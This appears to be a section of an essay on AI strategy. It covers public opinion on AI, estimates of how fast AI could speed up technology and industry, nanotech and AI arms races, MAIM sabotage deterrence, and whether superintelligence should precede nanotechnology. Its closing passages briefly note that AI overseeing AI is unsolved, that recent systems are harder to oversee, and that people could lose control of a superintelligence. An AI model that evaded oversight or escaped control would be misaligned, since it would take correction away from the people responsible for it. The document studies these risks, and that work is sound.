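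Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of adults said so, and 8 percent said development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Many people would therefore already be worried about AI before a sudden change, though they may still have no plan for it. In the AI 2027 scenario, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain in July 2027, but the government lets it continue because it fears losing to China.

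None of these figures strongly favors one forecast. *AI 2027* predicts that by late 2026 AI will have taken some jobs and created others, and that junior programmers will struggle to find work, so low unemployment is as consistent with that scenario as with the gradual forecasts. Second Thoughts argued that the two camps' predictions would hardly differ until AI was far stronger. Lifland replied that useful evidence would come earlier, but people would have to look for it carefully.

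Measures on which the forecasts differ would give better evidence. If *AI 2027* is right, the speed-up inside AI companies should keep rising through 2027, long before it appears in national output. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, hospitals, courts and schools should change slowly even as the models improve. The main figures for testing Kulveit and colleagues' forecast are the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of taxes that comes from workers. Both could fall for years while unemployment stayed at 4 percent.

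## How one disruptor could trigger or prevent another

A superintelligence might invent the nanotechnology that chemists have not managed to build, and governments that expected either technology might go to war over it. A war could delay AI by destroying chip factories, or speed it up by frightening governments into a crash program.

### A century of technology in ten years

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) predicted that the first superintelligence would probably be quick to develop any technology people can already foresee. His main example was mature molecular manufacturing, which he expected to bring very powerful computers and weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power." He reasoned that a superintelligence would be better at research than any person, and possibly than everyone together. This supports the claim that it would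 succeed where people have failed, but is little evidence of how long it would take.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought have tried to estimate how fast technology could advance by applying Charles Jones's equation to technology as a whole, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. The world's research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year, which in their model improves technology by 1.25 percent a year. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort would first have to jump about 22-fold. It would then have to grow by 40 percent a year to sustain that pace, because ideas get harder to find. After ten years, research effort would be about 620 times its original level.

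AI could supply far more than that. In their conservative case, AI first matches all human researchers, and research effort then grows fivefold a year for a decade, or about ten million-fold in total. By the equation, this would produce more than 300 years of progress.

These figures cover only thinking, but research also needs laboratories. Chan and colleagues warn that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, new materials need new supply chains, and regulators have to approve the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a 70 percent weight in research and holding everything else fixed. The increase in effort needed for a century of progress in a decade then goes from 620-fold to about 7,400-fold, still far below ten million.

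But this formula assumes that extra thinking never loses much of its value. In a footnote, they consider an alternative suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. Effort reaches ten million times its starting level only at the end of the decade, and progress is then just 13 times as fast. If effort grows steadily, progress over the decade averages about seven times its starting pace, which gives 70 years of progress instead of 300. Even that estimate is generous, because it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

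MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best experiments, and could get more out of simulations and old data. They point to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what it did in one. AlphaFold is a good example of how much AI can get from old experiments, but it could not have done this without learning from structures that laboratories had spent about half a century collecting.

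Nobody has done most of the experiments needed to build an assembler. Suppose the path from soft molecular machines to hard ones takes 500 rounds of building and testing, each taking a week and depending on the last. The work would last almost ten years, however fast the AI thought between rounds. If the AI could predict enough results to skip nine rounds out of ten, the work would take about a year. Bostrom's claim is therefore plausible if "quickly" means years, but much harder to defend if it means days.

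### Factories that build factories

New designs change little until somebody manufactures them. Today, a company that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, they could also build more robots, power plants and factories, and output could keep doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion.

In one example, automated factories can double their number in two years, but a quarter of them make other goods, so the total doubles about every two and a half years. In another, a robot works five times as many hours as a person and does $250,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in under six months. Physics allows much faster growth, since fruit flies can double their total weight in less than a week.

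The robot example uses today's wages, but as robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall and each would take longer to pay for itself. Power plants and advanced factories also take time to build, usually one to three years, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. And today's robots are not ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare their dexterity in everyday settings to that of an extremely drunk person.

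They expect growth to start fairly gradually for this reason, but think it could go on for a long time. People use energy equal to only about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Industry would take 17 years to grow a hundredfold if output doubled every two and a half years, and a little over three years if it doubled every six months.

A much larger industry could also build many more nuclear weapons. Today's stock of warheads limits how large a nuclear war can get, but that limit would matter little if factories could make a thousand times as many. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals but would be much more likely with arsenals many times larger. Their confidence about today's arsenals goes beyond what the National Academies' review supports.

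### The value of a head start

Mark Gubrud argued in the late 1990s that this kind of manufacturing would also make war more likely. His paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* starts from the stalemate of mutually assured destruction, in which neither side gains much by striking first or by building a somewhat larger arsenal.

Self-replicating weapons factories would change this, because the number of weapons would matter again and would grow exponentially. Gubrud supposed that replicators might copy themselves every 15 minutes. A country that started one generation late would have half as many as its rival, and one that started an hour late would have a sixteenth. Each government would therefore want to start first, and one that found itself ahead might attack before its rival caught up.

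The strength of this argument depends on the doubling time. The table shows the advantage a country would gain from starting a month early if both sides then grew at the same rate.

| Doubling time | Example | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | automated factories | 1.02 to 1 |
| 6 months | robots that pay for themselves | 1.12 to 1 |
| 1 week | industry that grows like fruit flies | about 20 to 1 |
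| 15 minutes | Gubrud's replicators | raw materials are the only limit |

At the first two doubling times, a government could discover its rival's buildup a month late and lose almost nothing. The early years of an industrial explosion might therefore be fairly stable. Gubrud's problem arises when production doubles faster than governments can notice and respond.

Gubrud added that the two sides' weapons would mix in the oceans and in space, which neither side owns. As the number of weapons grew, they would be closer to enemy weapons, and each side would have less warning of an attack. Swarms of small sensors might also find the submarines that now guarantee retaliation.

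He thought nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined, and that a worried country could build more of them. The world had made about 125,000 since 1945, and he thought the United States could make hundreds of thousands with ordinary methods. Existing arsenals might therefore stop the first country with nanotechnology from attacking the others. He also doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to disarm its rivals, but he expected the fear that one might to drive an arms race anyway.

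Gubrud thought AI could cause the same instability without assemblers. People limit how fast a country can arm because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. A fully automated arms industry would have none of these limits and could in principle copy itself, though more slowly than molecular machines.

### When a small lead becomes a large one

AI might create a decisive lead before anyone built a new factory. Chan and colleagues argue that a country could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations, for example in cyberwarfare, into a decisive one. They also argue that this prospect could tempt rivals to attack first or threaten to. If two countries are six months apart and AI then makes progress ten times as fast, the leader will soon be ahead by what would have been five years of progress at the old rate. The follower's best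 chance to act comes before then, when there is the least evidence of the coming lead.

A lead in AI might turn out to be less useful than either side feared. Chan and colleagues note that AI capabilities spread to other developers, and that AI might strengthen defense more than attack in some fields. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to cause destruction. But a government can start a war over an advantage that doesn't exist. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might fight to secure the benefits of AI or to deny them to a rival. In both cases, the decision would depend on what leaders expected AI to do.

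Leaders would also have less time to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century squeezed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had needed to decide in 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

### Deterrence by sabotage

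In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the temptation to attack as a deterrent. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," or MAIM, after mutually assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would have little reason to try. The rivals could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers if nothing else worked.

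*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may happen by default. It would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could sabotage it, and both conditions are doubtful.

Hendrycks has proposed forbidding fully automated AI research by a fleet of thousands of AIs, which he thinks would take months and be visible from outside. But automation happens gradually. At Anthropic, the share of research and development done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. A foreign government would have had to decide what percentage justified an attack, probably without knowing the current one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats this as the plan's central difficulty.

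Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky cofounded, argues that this is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a step it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers who discovered damage to a model could restore a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. MIRI admits the exercises are a small sample.

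A delay could preserve a balance of power. If one country is seven months ahead, its rival only has to delay it by seven months to catch up. However, the leader would probably retaliate, and if both sides lost the same amount of time, the gap would stay the same.

Better protection for AI projects might make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if the projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that it can be hard to tell who attacked an AI project. By contrast, a country under nuclear attack can usually see where the missiles came from.

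Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them. They are probably right that superpowers would be tempted to make such threats. This makes it more important that the resulting standoff be stable, but it doesn't show that it would be.

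MIRI would put the forbidden step much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers. These activities are easier to see than a change in how a company does research, but forbidding them would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND favors mutual restraint and reassurance over threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on being able to withstand a rival's advances, whoever is ahead. This strategy requires neither an agreement nor knowledge of the rival's laboratories, and it gives a country less reason to start a war to avoid coming second, because the country expects to survive that outcome.

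### What a war would do to AI

Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Companies can move their work to other data centers, but chip factories are much harder to replace. Most of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and a war there could cut off the supply for years.

If the supply of new chips stopped, the chips that companies already owned would keep working. If more computing power accounts for half of AI progress, as Forethought assumes, losing new chips would at first slow progress by about half. It might slow progress much less if AI could already do most of the research, because an intelligence explosion through software alone would need no new chips. A nuclear war that destroyed power grids and supply chains would delay AI far longer.

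The threat of war could increase spending on nanotechnology. Gubrud expected skepticism to hold back this spending unless a compelling threat appeared, like the one that prompted the American atomic bomb project.

Money would make less difference to AI, because leading AI companies already spend a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined, according to Chan and colleagues. But a frightened government could speed up AI by pooling the chips of competing companies, waiving building permits and cutting safety tests short. Sabotage might provoke a similar response. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret weapons program.

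### Which should come first?

Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. He thought somebody would probably build superintelligence eventually, so people would face its risks in either order. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could protect them from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive it without that help and then face superintelligence too. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

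Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk, but a friendly superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1 percent.

| Order | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% |
| Superintelligence first | 0.80 × 0.99 = 79% |
| Superintelligence first, but haste raises its risk to 30% | 0.70 × 0.99 = 69% |

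With these numbers, developing superintelligence before nanotechnology lowers the total risk by about seven percentage points, but rushing to do so can easily add more risk than that. If nanotechnology carried only a 1 percent risk, the reduction would be less than one point. No laboratory is close to building an assembler, so superintelligence will probably come first without any effort to speed it up, and Bostrom's argument gives little reason to hurry now.

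The benefit also depends on having a superintelligence that does what people want, which nobody knows how to ensure. Chan and colleagues write that reliably using AI to oversee other AI is an unsolved problem, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

Even an obedient superintelligence might not prevent a nanotechnology arms race, because people want different things. Bostrom warned that its makers might design it to serve only themselves. If two hostile governments each had a superintelligence that followed orders perfectly, both could order it to develop nanotechnology and win the arms race that Gubrud described. On Bostrom's account, it would develop the technology quickly. His argument therefore holds only if the superintelligence protects everyone or its owners have agreed on limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power may be feasible only before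 an intelligence explosion, while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

Gubrud saw an advantage in the opposite order, with assemblers arriving before advanced AI, because people would have time to get used to factories that copy themselves. If advanced AI came first, the step from breakthrough to mass production would probably be too fast to control. His point about speed is reasonable, but developing assemblers first would mean facing nanotechnology without a superintelligence's help.

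Bostrom later put more weight on the danger of superintelligence itself. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's discussion of his 2014 book, describes his distinction between state risks, which add up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, and step risks, which come with a single transition. He judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk of AI. Nuclear war is a state risk, and if its chance is between 0.1 and 1 percent a year, delaying superintelligence by ten years would add a 1 to 10 percent chance of a nuclear war before superintelligence could help prevent it. The delay would be worth that risk if people used it to reduce the risk from superintelligence by more. Humanity would also be more likely to recover from most nuclear wars than from losing control of a superintelligence.
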